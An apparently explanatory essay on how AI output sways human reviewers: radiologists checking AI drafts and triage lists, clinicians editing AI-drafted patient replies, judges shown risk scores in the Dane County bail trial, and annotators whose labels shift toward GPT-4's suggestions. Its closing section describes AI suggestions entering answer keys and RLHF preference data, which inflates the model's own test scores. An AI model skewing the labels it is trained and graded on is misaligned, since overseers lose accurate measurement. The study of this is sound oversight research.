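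Mixing more unflagged scans into the top of the list would also weaken readers' expectations. With eight flagged and eight random unflagged scans, about 20% of the first batch would be urgent instead of 37.5%. But it would take 25.5 minutes on average for a flagged scan to be read, almost twice as long as before. Full mixing makes more sense in screening, where the order within a day hardly matters, than in an emergency department.

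Of these checks, only the comparison of delays has come close to a real test, in Woznitza and colleagues' pooled figures. None of these studies pulled random unflagged scans forward in a working hospital or mixed them with flagged ones to keep readers alert. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* describes a related experiment, in which two experts read 1,795 brain scans in blocks of about 23, with AI in one session and without it in the other. The AI both reordered each block and labelled suspected emergencies in red, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from that of the label. The same problem arises when hospitals introduce several AI functions together. For example, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) examines a sorted list combined with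 AI-drafted reports.

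## Reports and replies that start from an AI draft

A radiologist who writes a report from scratch has to look at each part of the image to describe it. With an AI draft, the task becomes finding errors in sentences that are already written, and the radiologist can approve "the bones are normal" without looking at the bones. A draft also contains many small judgments, whereas the wrong mammogram categories that researchers have planted were single values.

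Omissions in a draft can be harder to catch than false statements. If the draft wrongly mentions a broken rib, the radiologist knows where to look and can see that the rib is intact, but if it leaves out a lump in the lung, nothing in the text points to it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal documents. A lawyer can look up a case that the AI cited, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, also suggests that omissions are harder to spot.

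A template with a line for each common finding can make the AI's omissions easier to catch. If the AI misses fluid around the lung, the draft contains a false statement, "no pleural effusion", which the radiologist can check against the image. A free-text draft might not mention the space around the lungs. The template doesn't help with findings that have no line.

Fluent wording might also make people trust a draft more than a bare score. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

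### What the number of edits shows

Hospitals can easily measure how much people change a draft by using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For example, an 11-word draft might read, "The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion." The table shows three reports that a radiologist might sign and the number of word edits in each, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

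| Signed report | Edits | Edits per word of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion. | 0 | 0 |
| The heart is normal in size. There is a small left pleural effusion. | 3 | 0.27 |
| Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. | 6 | 0.55 |

In the second report, the radiologist replaces "no" with "a" and inserts "small" and "left", which could change the patient's treatment. The third report takes twice as many edits but means the same as the draft. Correcting a single word can matter a great deal. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve "severe".

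If the X-ray shows a normal heart, no fluid and nothing else, the radiologist was right to change nothing in the first report. If it also shows a broken rib, the radiologist has signed a report that misses a fracture. The edit distance is zero in both cases, so a low average edit distance can mean that the drafts are good or that people are not reading them carefully.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median number of edits per word of the draft at one US hospital system was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. The AI was given the radiologist's name, so it could learn to imitate that person's style, which would reduce edits without making the drafts more accurate.

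A hospital can learn more by also generating drafts that nobody sees and measuring how much they differ from the reports radiologists write alone. If it takes 0.70 edits per word to turn the hidden drafts into the final reports and 0.31 for the visible ones, seeing a draft clearly changes what radiologists write. The hospital would still have to find out whether it changes the findings or only the wording.

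### Time and quality in radiology

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that radiologists in the 12-hospital system wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they used the tool. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. Radiologists who did not use the tool got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the radiologists chose when to use a draft, and they may have chosen X-rays that suited it.

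Other radiologists then rated 800 of these reports without knowing which half came from drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy or in the number of reports with omissions. However, these raters were also checking finished text, so they might have missed a finding that the draft left out and the first radiologist overlooked. Huang and colleagues suggest that a future study could have two radiologists read the same X-rays.

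Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had two junior radiologists report separately on each of 296 patients at three hospitals in China, one starting from an AI draft and one without it. Reports took an average of 120.6 seconds with the draft and 147.6 without, and experts gave them average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12. The scores also varied less with drafts, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented poor reports. Different radiologists worked with and without drafts, so a difference in skill could explain part of the gap. A senior radiologist also corrected and finalised every report, so the results don't show what would happen if junior radiologists signed their own.

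Neither study controlled how often the drafts were wrong. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) did so in a small pilot. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a template that described everything as normal or from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the drafts.

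The final reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template (about 11 errors in 29 reports) and 0.27 with the drafts (about 8 in 30), so the pilot was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. Acosta and colleagues also don't report the share of planted errors that readers corrected, which would be the most direct measure of checking. Their software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, which draws attention to false findings but doesn't help readers notice findings the draft left out. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

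### What a 12-second sign-off can verify

The largest time saving was in the Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues. Eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then on the same X-rays with AI after a four-week break. The AI software listed suspected findings for them to accept or reject and put the accepted ones into a report. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For the 415 X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

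Some of that saving probably has other causes. The radiologists had seen the X-rays before. The first session's times came from a different computer system and appear to be in whole minutes, so the starting figure is rough. The AI also reordered the list, putting the X-rays it classed as normal after the more urgent ones, which may have shortened reading times too.

The AI looked for ten kinds of finding, so a radiologist who spent all 12 seconds checking for them would have 1.2 seconds for each. That would leave no time to compare the image with an earlier one, or to look for bone lesions and misplaced tubes, which this AI did not cover. An experienced radiologist can probably rule out a large collection of fluid or a badly enlarged heart at a glance, but has to search for a small nodule partly hidden by a rib. So a 12-second sign-off can show that nothing obvious contradicted the report,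 but it is poor evidence that the radiologist searched the lungs.

The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, which Sridharan and colleagues take as evidence of active checking. This is reasonable evidence that the radiologists checked for false findings, but they added a finding in only 3.1% of cases. The AI may have flagged too much and missed little. Or the radiologists may have checked the listed findings and spent less effort looking for others, since the software made them respond to each suggestion but not search for anything else.

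The hospital could probably find out from its existing records, because the same radiologists had already reported on the same X-rays without AI. It could look for findings that appear in the report written without AI but not in the one written with it, then have an independent reader judge which report was right. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess accuracy.

A report can take less time because it needs less writing, even when the reading is careful. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six residents and two medical students as they reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The last row of the table gives their agreement with an expert panel, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

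| Average | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Eye movements across the image | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Replacing free text with an empty template saved 51 seconds, and having AI fill in the template saved only another 12. Readers moved their eyes across the image less than half as often with the AI-filled template as with free text, but they agreed with the experts more. The AI alone agreed with the experts even more, at 0.81, so the readers' edits made the reports worse on balance. A hospital that rewarded readers for editing more would have made the reports even worse.

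Review time is most useful for catching extreme cases. If someone signs a long CT report after four seconds, they can't have checked it. For longer reviews, it would be more useful to see whether people slow down when a draft is wrong. Someone who takes 12 seconds over correct drafts and 40 over drafts with planted errors is probably noticing the errors, while someone who takes 12 seconds over both probably isn't.

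### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors in the United States receive many messages from patients through hospital websites. Some hospitals use AI to draft each reply, and the doctor can edit the draft or start from a blank page.

In a five-week pilot at Stanford, clinicians started from the draft an average of 20% of the time when one was available, as Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. That average weights each of the 162 clinicians equally. Overall, they used about 14% of the drafts, because those who replied most tended to use them less. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe another hospital where clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% later, after nurses had joined the pilot. They sent only 2.6% with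 little or no editing.

These figures don't fully measure the AI's influence, because a doctor can read a draft, start a blank reply and still repeat the draft's advice. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found signs that doctors spend time on the drafts. They examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego, and randomly chose which of the 52 volunteers got drafts first. With drafts available, physicians read for 21.8% longer before starting a reply. Their replies were 17.9% longer, but the time they took to write them did not change significantly.

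Two of the replies show that edit distance is a poor measure of how much the medical content changed. For a patient with elbow pain, the AI's draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a recent injury. Another physician made a much smaller edit that was at least as important. It kept most of a friendly draft, including the remarks about a holiday and a trip to Thailand, but replaced an offer to prescribe a particular dose of a drug with a warning that the dose might be too high.

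The time savings are inconsistent. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in time, although clinicians' average rating of how demanding the work felt dropped from 61 to 47 out of 100. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study that found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations suggesting that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found low use and inconsistent savings.

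A simulation with planted errors casts doubt on whether doctors catch most mistakes, despite their heavy editing in these pilots. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One had a misspelled drug name and another had outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

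At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error, so they sent at least 52 of the 80 faulty replies uncorrected. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four physicians edited each draft but left the error in. An edited reply therefore doesn't prove that the doctor checked the advice. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

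The simulation doesn't show how many of these mistakes the drafts caused, because nobody answered the same messages without a draft. Some physicians might have mistaken the child's condition for a stomach bug anyway. But few would have misspelled the drug's name in the same way on their own, so the draft probably caused that error.

The results also count against the idea that people find omissions harder to notice. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, catching roughly a quarter to a third of each. But there were only four faulty drafts, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. The symptoms that the AI failed to act on were also in the patient's message, so the physicians could check the draft against it. A radiologist has to find a lump the AI left out by looking at an image, which may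 be harder.

### Equal quality or too few cases

On a favourable reading of the radiology studies, drafts save time and the reports are just as good. Huang and colleagues' blinded reviews and Bai and colleagues' quality scores support this for typical reports. But most X-rays are not difficult, and serious misses are so rare that average scores would barely change if drafts made these misses more common.

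Huang and colleagues had their system screen 97,651 X-rays in the background for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. The radiologists reported only 33, and the system had missed nine of them, most of which the radiologists described as small or uncertain. At the same rate, the 11,980 reports written from drafts would include about four of these emergencies, and the AI would have missed about one. The 400 drafted reports that colleagues reviewed would probably include none. The study therefore can't show whether radiologists still notice a collapsed lung when the draft leaves it out.

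Detecting an increase in even common errors would require a larger review than Huang and colleagues', which had 400 reports of each kind. If 2% of reports contained a serious error without drafts and 4% with them, researchers would need to review more than 1,100 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written from drafts, compared with 16 of the earlier ones. These similar counts are weak evidence that the drafts didn't add errors, because with so few corrections, the true rate could have halved or doubled. The counts also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

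The wider literature has the same weaknesses. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and rated none at low risk of bias. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. A newer experiment, in *Astra* (2026), involved six radiologists and 80 CT scans. Short studies may also miss a gradual decline in attention.

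The evidence supports a modest time saving on routine radiology reports, at least with this kind of AI. But the studies are too small to show what happens to the rare patient whose serious finding the draft leaves out, so they don't justify checking those reports less.

### Rules for checking a draft

A hospital could have radiologists record their main findings before the draft opens. None of these studies of drafts tested this, and answering first gave only partial protection in the experiments on single suggestions. But it might not take long, since Khoobi and colleagues' readers needed only 12 seconds more to fill in an empty template than to correct one the AI had filled in. The software could then show only the differences between the radiologist's template and the AI's. Doctors answering messages could first record whether the patient needs urgent care, which was the issue in two of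 the four planted errors.

A second AI can also check the finished text. Yi and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, found 82.7% of the errors that researchers had inserted into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3%, and other radiologists and residents found 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1. An AI can spot a report that mentions the left lung in one sentence and the right in the next, but if it reads only the text, it can't find a lump that was left out.

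AI checkers seem to have particular trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so using several systems helps, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

A checker can do better if it has the original material to compare with the draft. *One note in three* (2026) describes a system that lists the important facts from a medical consultation and then looks for each one in the AI-written note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of notes without one. Suppose 30 of every 100 notes leave out something important. The system would flag about seven of them and two of the others. Of the 91 notes it did not flag, 25% would still have an omission, barely better than the original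 30%. A flag is therefore worth acting on, but doctors shouldn't check unflagged notes any less carefully.

Doctors could also focus on what AI drafts tend to leave out. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most common omissions were patients' social circumstances and worries, normal examination findings, and symptoms patients had reported. A short checklist could cover these, but the study does not show whether one would lead doctors to add the missing information.

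A hospital could measure the drafts' effect by hiding them in a random share of cases. In Huang and colleagues' study, drafts saved radiologists an average of 29.4 seconds per report, so hiding one draft in 20 would have added about five hours of work across 11,980 reports. Radiologists who had seen neither the drafts nor the signed reports could then read a sample of images from both groups and compare their findings with the signed reports.

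To study rare misses, the hospital would also need to plant omissions in the drafts. It could take old X-rays with confirmed findings, remove one finding from each draft, and have some radiologists report with the altered draft and others with none. If radiologists missed 20% of the removed findings without a draft and 30% with one, about 300 readings in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

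## Risk scores shown to judges in some cases and withheld in others

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed its judges a computed risk score in about half of their bail hearings, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest.

At these hearings, a judge (in Dane County, an official called a commissioner) decides how a newly arrested person can leave jail before trial. With a signature bond, the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, they must first deposit money with the court. The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble.

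The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It rates the risks that a person will miss a court date and that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It is a simple points formula based on age and criminal history, and doesn't use race or gender. A second formula, which reflects local policy, uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

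### Even and odd case numbers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the court decided when the judge would see the risk scores. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes also heard about the person's job and family.

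According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the lawyers on both sides also got the printout. A defence lawyer could have cited a low score in court, so the trial measures the printout's effect on the whole hearing, including any effect of the criminal history printed on it.

The first year's data cover the first hearings of 1,891 people. The percentages below come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts.

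| Outcome | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the score moved towards its recommendations in both directions, and the changes cancelled out in the total amount of cash bail. A court that tracked only that total would have concluded that the score had no influence. The agreement rate alone would have overstated the score's influence, because judges who hadn't seen the recommendation matched it 70% of the time. Showing the score produced a net increase of 5.6 matching decisions per 100. The court could calculate this only because staff had also scored the cases where they withheld the score.

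### Outcomes that nobody sees

More agreement with the recommendations is an improvement only if they are better than the decisions they replace. To test this, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who would not commit a new crime if released on one, or set cash bail for someone who would.

Nobody sees how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Some stay in jail, and others pay and leave but may behave differently because their money is at stake. Researchers can't assume that either group would have behaved like people with similar records who got signature bonds, because the judge may have set bail for a reason that the records don't show. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

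Random assignment provides a way around it. Imai and colleagues' counts show how this works:

| Share of all cases in the group | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The first row shows one kind of mistake directly, and it was 1.1 points less common when judges saw the score. The other kind, needless cash bail, can't be observed directly. But the two groups were alike on average, so about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. When judges saw the score, the share of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble was 0.7 points higher, so the share who got needless cash bail must have been 0.7 points lower. We can measure this difference between the groups, but not the number of needless bail decisions in either one.

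The two kinds of mistake together fell by a little under two points. On these raw counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about nine points to a rise of more than five. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for people's records, also found no significant improvement in either kind of mistake. They present this as an illustration of their method, using interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The printout did not measurably improve decisions, but the data can't rule out a modest benefit.

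Their definition of a correct decision also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. It counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime on bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, estimates that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. On that estimate, most of the cash bail counted as correct would not have prevented the crime.

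### Replacing the judge

The court never let the PSA score decide a case by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate what would have happened if it had, because the results would have differed only in cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation.

In 195 of the 943 cases with the score hidden, the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. The court knows how those people behaved. Suppose that 120 committed no new crime and 75 did. Following the PSA would then have added 120 needless bail decisions. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, but following the PSA could have avoided at most 89 needless bail decisions. Overall, it would have added at least 31.

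The total number of mistakes is less certain. The PSA would have made 44 fewer mistakes than the judge if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, and 134 more if none would have. The researchers narrowed such ranges by combining the two halves of the trial.

The researchers found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail, with no clear difference in the other kind of mistake. Whether that makes it worse than a judge depends on how much each mistake matters. With new crimes as the outcome, the evidence clearly favours the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a crime. If the two are equally bad, the result is ambiguous. The evidence did not clearly favour the PSA at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

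They also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to decide each case. It too would have set substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did. This result is little evidence about current models, and Llama 3 did not have the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments. But researchers could run a newer model on the same records and compare its decisions with the judges', without another trial.

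Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for cases in which judges should see the score. The best simple rule was to show it only when the risks of a missed court date and a new crime were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even that rule would have reduced the rate of mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### How far judges moved

The final report confirms that the printout had some influence. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when it was hidden. Most of those who lost out on a signature bond had to deposit $500 or less. But 28% of the group with the score and 27% of the group without it were involved in new crime, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

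*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), found that the type and amount of bail varied much less between cases when judges had the printout. An average would hide this effect too. It could mean that judges treated similar people more alike, or that they paid less attention to differences the score leaves out.

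Imai and colleagues found that showing judges the risk scores had little overall effect on their decisions, though it may have had opposite effects on men and women. When judges were shown the scores, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, and the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Both changes could be due to chance.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal justice and similarly concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing a computer's. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the influence of the recommendations faded over time.

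The review says that judges in the Dane County trial who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. According to the counts, the correct figure is 76%, and 70% is how often judges who had not seen the recommendations agreed with them. The review also finds no evidence of over-reliance. This suggests that judges did not defer to the score wholesale, but the trial can't show how often a wrong recommendation led a judge to drop a correct decision.

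### Why judges moved less than radiologists

In Dane County, a recommendation for cash bail raised its use by eight percentage points. Wrong AI suggestions had a much larger effect on radiologists. The British screening readers' detection rate, for example, was 32 percentage points lower when they saw the output of an AI that had missed the cancers.

The results differ partly because the radiology experiments concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong, while the trial averaged over right and wrong recommendations, including many that the judge would have followed anyway. A fairer comparison would use only the cases where the judge and the PSA would have disagreed. Judges differed from the PSA in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so the printout removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements, which is still a modest influence.

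Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score did not predict risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. It may work better in other places, where Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that promotes the PSA, reports that people with higher scores miss court and are arrested significantly more often. A weak score would explain why outcomes did not improve, but it would not explain well why judges did not follow the score, since radiologists followed suggestions that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

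Distrust of the scores may have mattered more. Associated Press (2019) quotes Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge, complaining that some people treat a risk assessment "like a Magic 8 Ball that works". McNamara chaired the county committee on pretrial policy, so his view may have been common in the court, but one judge's remark is weak evidence of that.

The task is also different. A radiologist can overlook a tumour because the AI left it unmarked, whereas a bail judge has the main facts on paper and two lawyers to point them out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report anchoring in experiments with professional judges, but a risk score is only one of the possible anchors in a bail decision. They cite a 1975 study in which bail judges seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

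If so, the score should matter mainly in close cases. Madison365 describes a 2018 hearing in Dane County that the commissioner called a "close call". The man faced several minor charges and had missed court once, but the PSA recommended a signature bond. The commissioner followed the recommendation, though he might have made the same decision without it.

Finally, the trial may have underestimated the score's influence. The same judges worked with and without the score, and the formula is simple enough that they could have learned roughly how it rates people and applied this to cases where it was hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence that printouts in earlier cases did not affect later decisions, but slow learning would be harder to detect. The court could check whether decisions made without the score moved closer to the score's recommendations over the two and a half years.

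### How many cases it takes

Any organisation that logs its decisions can use random withholding as a routine check. Software picks some cases at random before anyone opens them. It runs the AI on every case but hides the output for the chosen ones from everyone involved in the decision. The organisation then compares decisions made with and without the output, separately for each answer the AI gave, so that opposite changes don't cancel out as they did in Dane County. If it keeps doing this, it can also see whether people come to rely on the AI more over time.

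The number of cases needed depends on how common the judgment is and how much the AI changes it. If people make a given judgment in a share p₁ of cases without the AI and p₂ with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an AI with no influence would seem to have some only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the change if it is real, at 80%. Suppose an AI raises the share of scans radiologists call suspicious from 20% to 25%. The part in square brackets is then 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Dividing the first by the second gives 139, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,100 scans in each group.

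| Share without the AI | Share with the AI | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| 5.2% | 6.3% | 7,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.75% | 15,600 |

The first and last rows both describe an increase of one half, but detecting the increase in the last row takes more than 50 times as many cases. With 15,600 cases in each group, the organisation would expect only 78 errors without the AI and 117 with it. Smaller groups would contain too few errors to tell a real difference from luck.

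The third row uses figures from Dane County. In Imai and colleagues' data, 5.2% of people were involved in new violent crime when the judge didn't see the score, and 6.3% when the judge did. With fewer than 1,000 people in each group, the trial was unlikely to show whether a difference of that size was real. It was large enough to detect a change of five or six percentage points in the use of cash bail.

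Influence on rare errors is also usually harder to measure than influence on common judgments. The software already records whether a radiologist called a scan suspicious, but someone has to determine whether the radiologist was right. A department that reads 100 scans a day could collect the 2,200 it needs for the second row in 22 working days, with almost no extra work. The last row would take 312 working days and, at ten minutes per scan, 5,200 hours of rechecking. Planting errors is quicker, but it tests only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

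The two groups need not be the same size. An organisation that hides the output in only a tenth of cases could detect the change from 20% to 25% with about 570 hidden cases and 5,100 visible ones. This takes more than twice as many cases in total as equal groups would, but roughly half as many people go without the AI.

### Whether withholding is fair

One objection is that withholding useful advice is unfair or dangerous. If a score helps judges recognise who is safe to release, defendants with odd case numbers, whose scores judges don't see, may spend days in jail needlessly. A hospital that hides a good AI's output may miss a cancer that the AI marked.

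In Dane County, nobody knew beforehand whether the advice was useful. Greiner and colleagues compare the experiment to a drug trial in which the control group receives the usual treatment. Harvard University's ethics board approved the experiment, and the county told defendants they were part of a study. The final report found neither benefits nor harm in the outcomes measured, so on this evidence people lost little by going without the score.

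Some people were probably better off when the judge did not see their score. Among those with a score of 5 for new crime, people whose judge did not see it were 13 percentage points more likely to leave without paying. This inequality seems unfair because it depended on a digit in the case number. Showing the score in every case would have removed it by making more of these people pay, with no measurable reduction in crime.

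The county stopped withholding the score in January 2020, seven months before the interim report and four years before the final one. Clark-Bernhardt wrote in a memo that the court would now provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The county made this change before it knew whether the score helped, and lost its best way to find out whether judges' use of it changed later.

The objection is stronger once there is good evidence that an AI prevents serious harm. Even then, withholding its output can do little damage. If an AI reduces serious errors from 0.75% of cases to 0.5%, hiding its output in 500 of 10,000 cases would cause about one extra error. Learning how much people depend on the AI is worth one more misfiled document, but it may not be worth one more missed cancer.

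A hospital can avoid most of that risk by using an answer-first protocol in the chosen cases instead of withholding the output, though this measures the AI's influence less accurately. It could also exempt the most urgent cases, but would then learn nothing about the AI's influence on them.

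## AI help for people who label data and rate AI answers

When people label data or rate AI answers, their judgments shape AI systems, whereas a risk score that sways a bail judge affects one defendant at a time. Developers train models on examples that people have labelled and test them against answer keys compiled from human labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a chatbot to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. So an AI that influences these people also influences its own training and test scores.

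*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when a model judges which of two answers is better, a habit in its writing can enter the preference labels and pass to the model that developers train on them. A human rater who makes the final choice would stop this only if the first model's opinion did not sway them.

### Suggestions that enter the answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this influence with 410 online annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" for someone whose workplace affected a health decision. Five people labelled each quote, and a label went into the answer key if at least three chose it.

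The researchers repeated this under four conditions, with different annotators each time. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels below each quote, under the heading "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list under a heading that said the tags came from AI. The fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose.

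| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Annotators without suggestions left 60% of GPT-4's labels out of the key, while those with suggestions left out 13% to 19%. So roughly 70% to 80% of the labels that people would otherwise have omitted got into the key. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, in the group with highlighted labels. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

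The annotators don't seem to have clicked through carelessly. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often with suggestions than without. They also spent longer on each quote with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54 without), though part of that time went on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They felt more confident in their answers too.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as a developer might, using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the AI's labels that are in the answer key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the AI found:

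F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an AI gives a label to 25 quotes, and the label is on 20 quotes in the answer key, with 12 quotes in common. Precision is 12/25, or 0.48, recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.53. Now suppose annotators see the AI's suggestions and produce a new key with the label on 24 quotes, 20 of which the AI also labeled. F1 rises to 0.82, although the AI's labels have not changed.

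Much the same happened in the experiment. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's answer key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the control group's key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's two scores were 0.28 and 0.82. A developer who saw only the higher scores might well decide that the model could label the rest of the data by itself.

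Using one model's suggestions to build the key for another may not solve the problem. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the key, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unaided annotators' labels. The two models' labels were more similar to each other than to people's, so a key that GPT-4 had influenced would probably inflate Llama's score too. The researchers did not test this directly.

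The suggestions also changed which motivations appeared common among New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, annotators found 19, making this one of the more common personal motivations instead of the rarest. A health department planning a campaign could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels.

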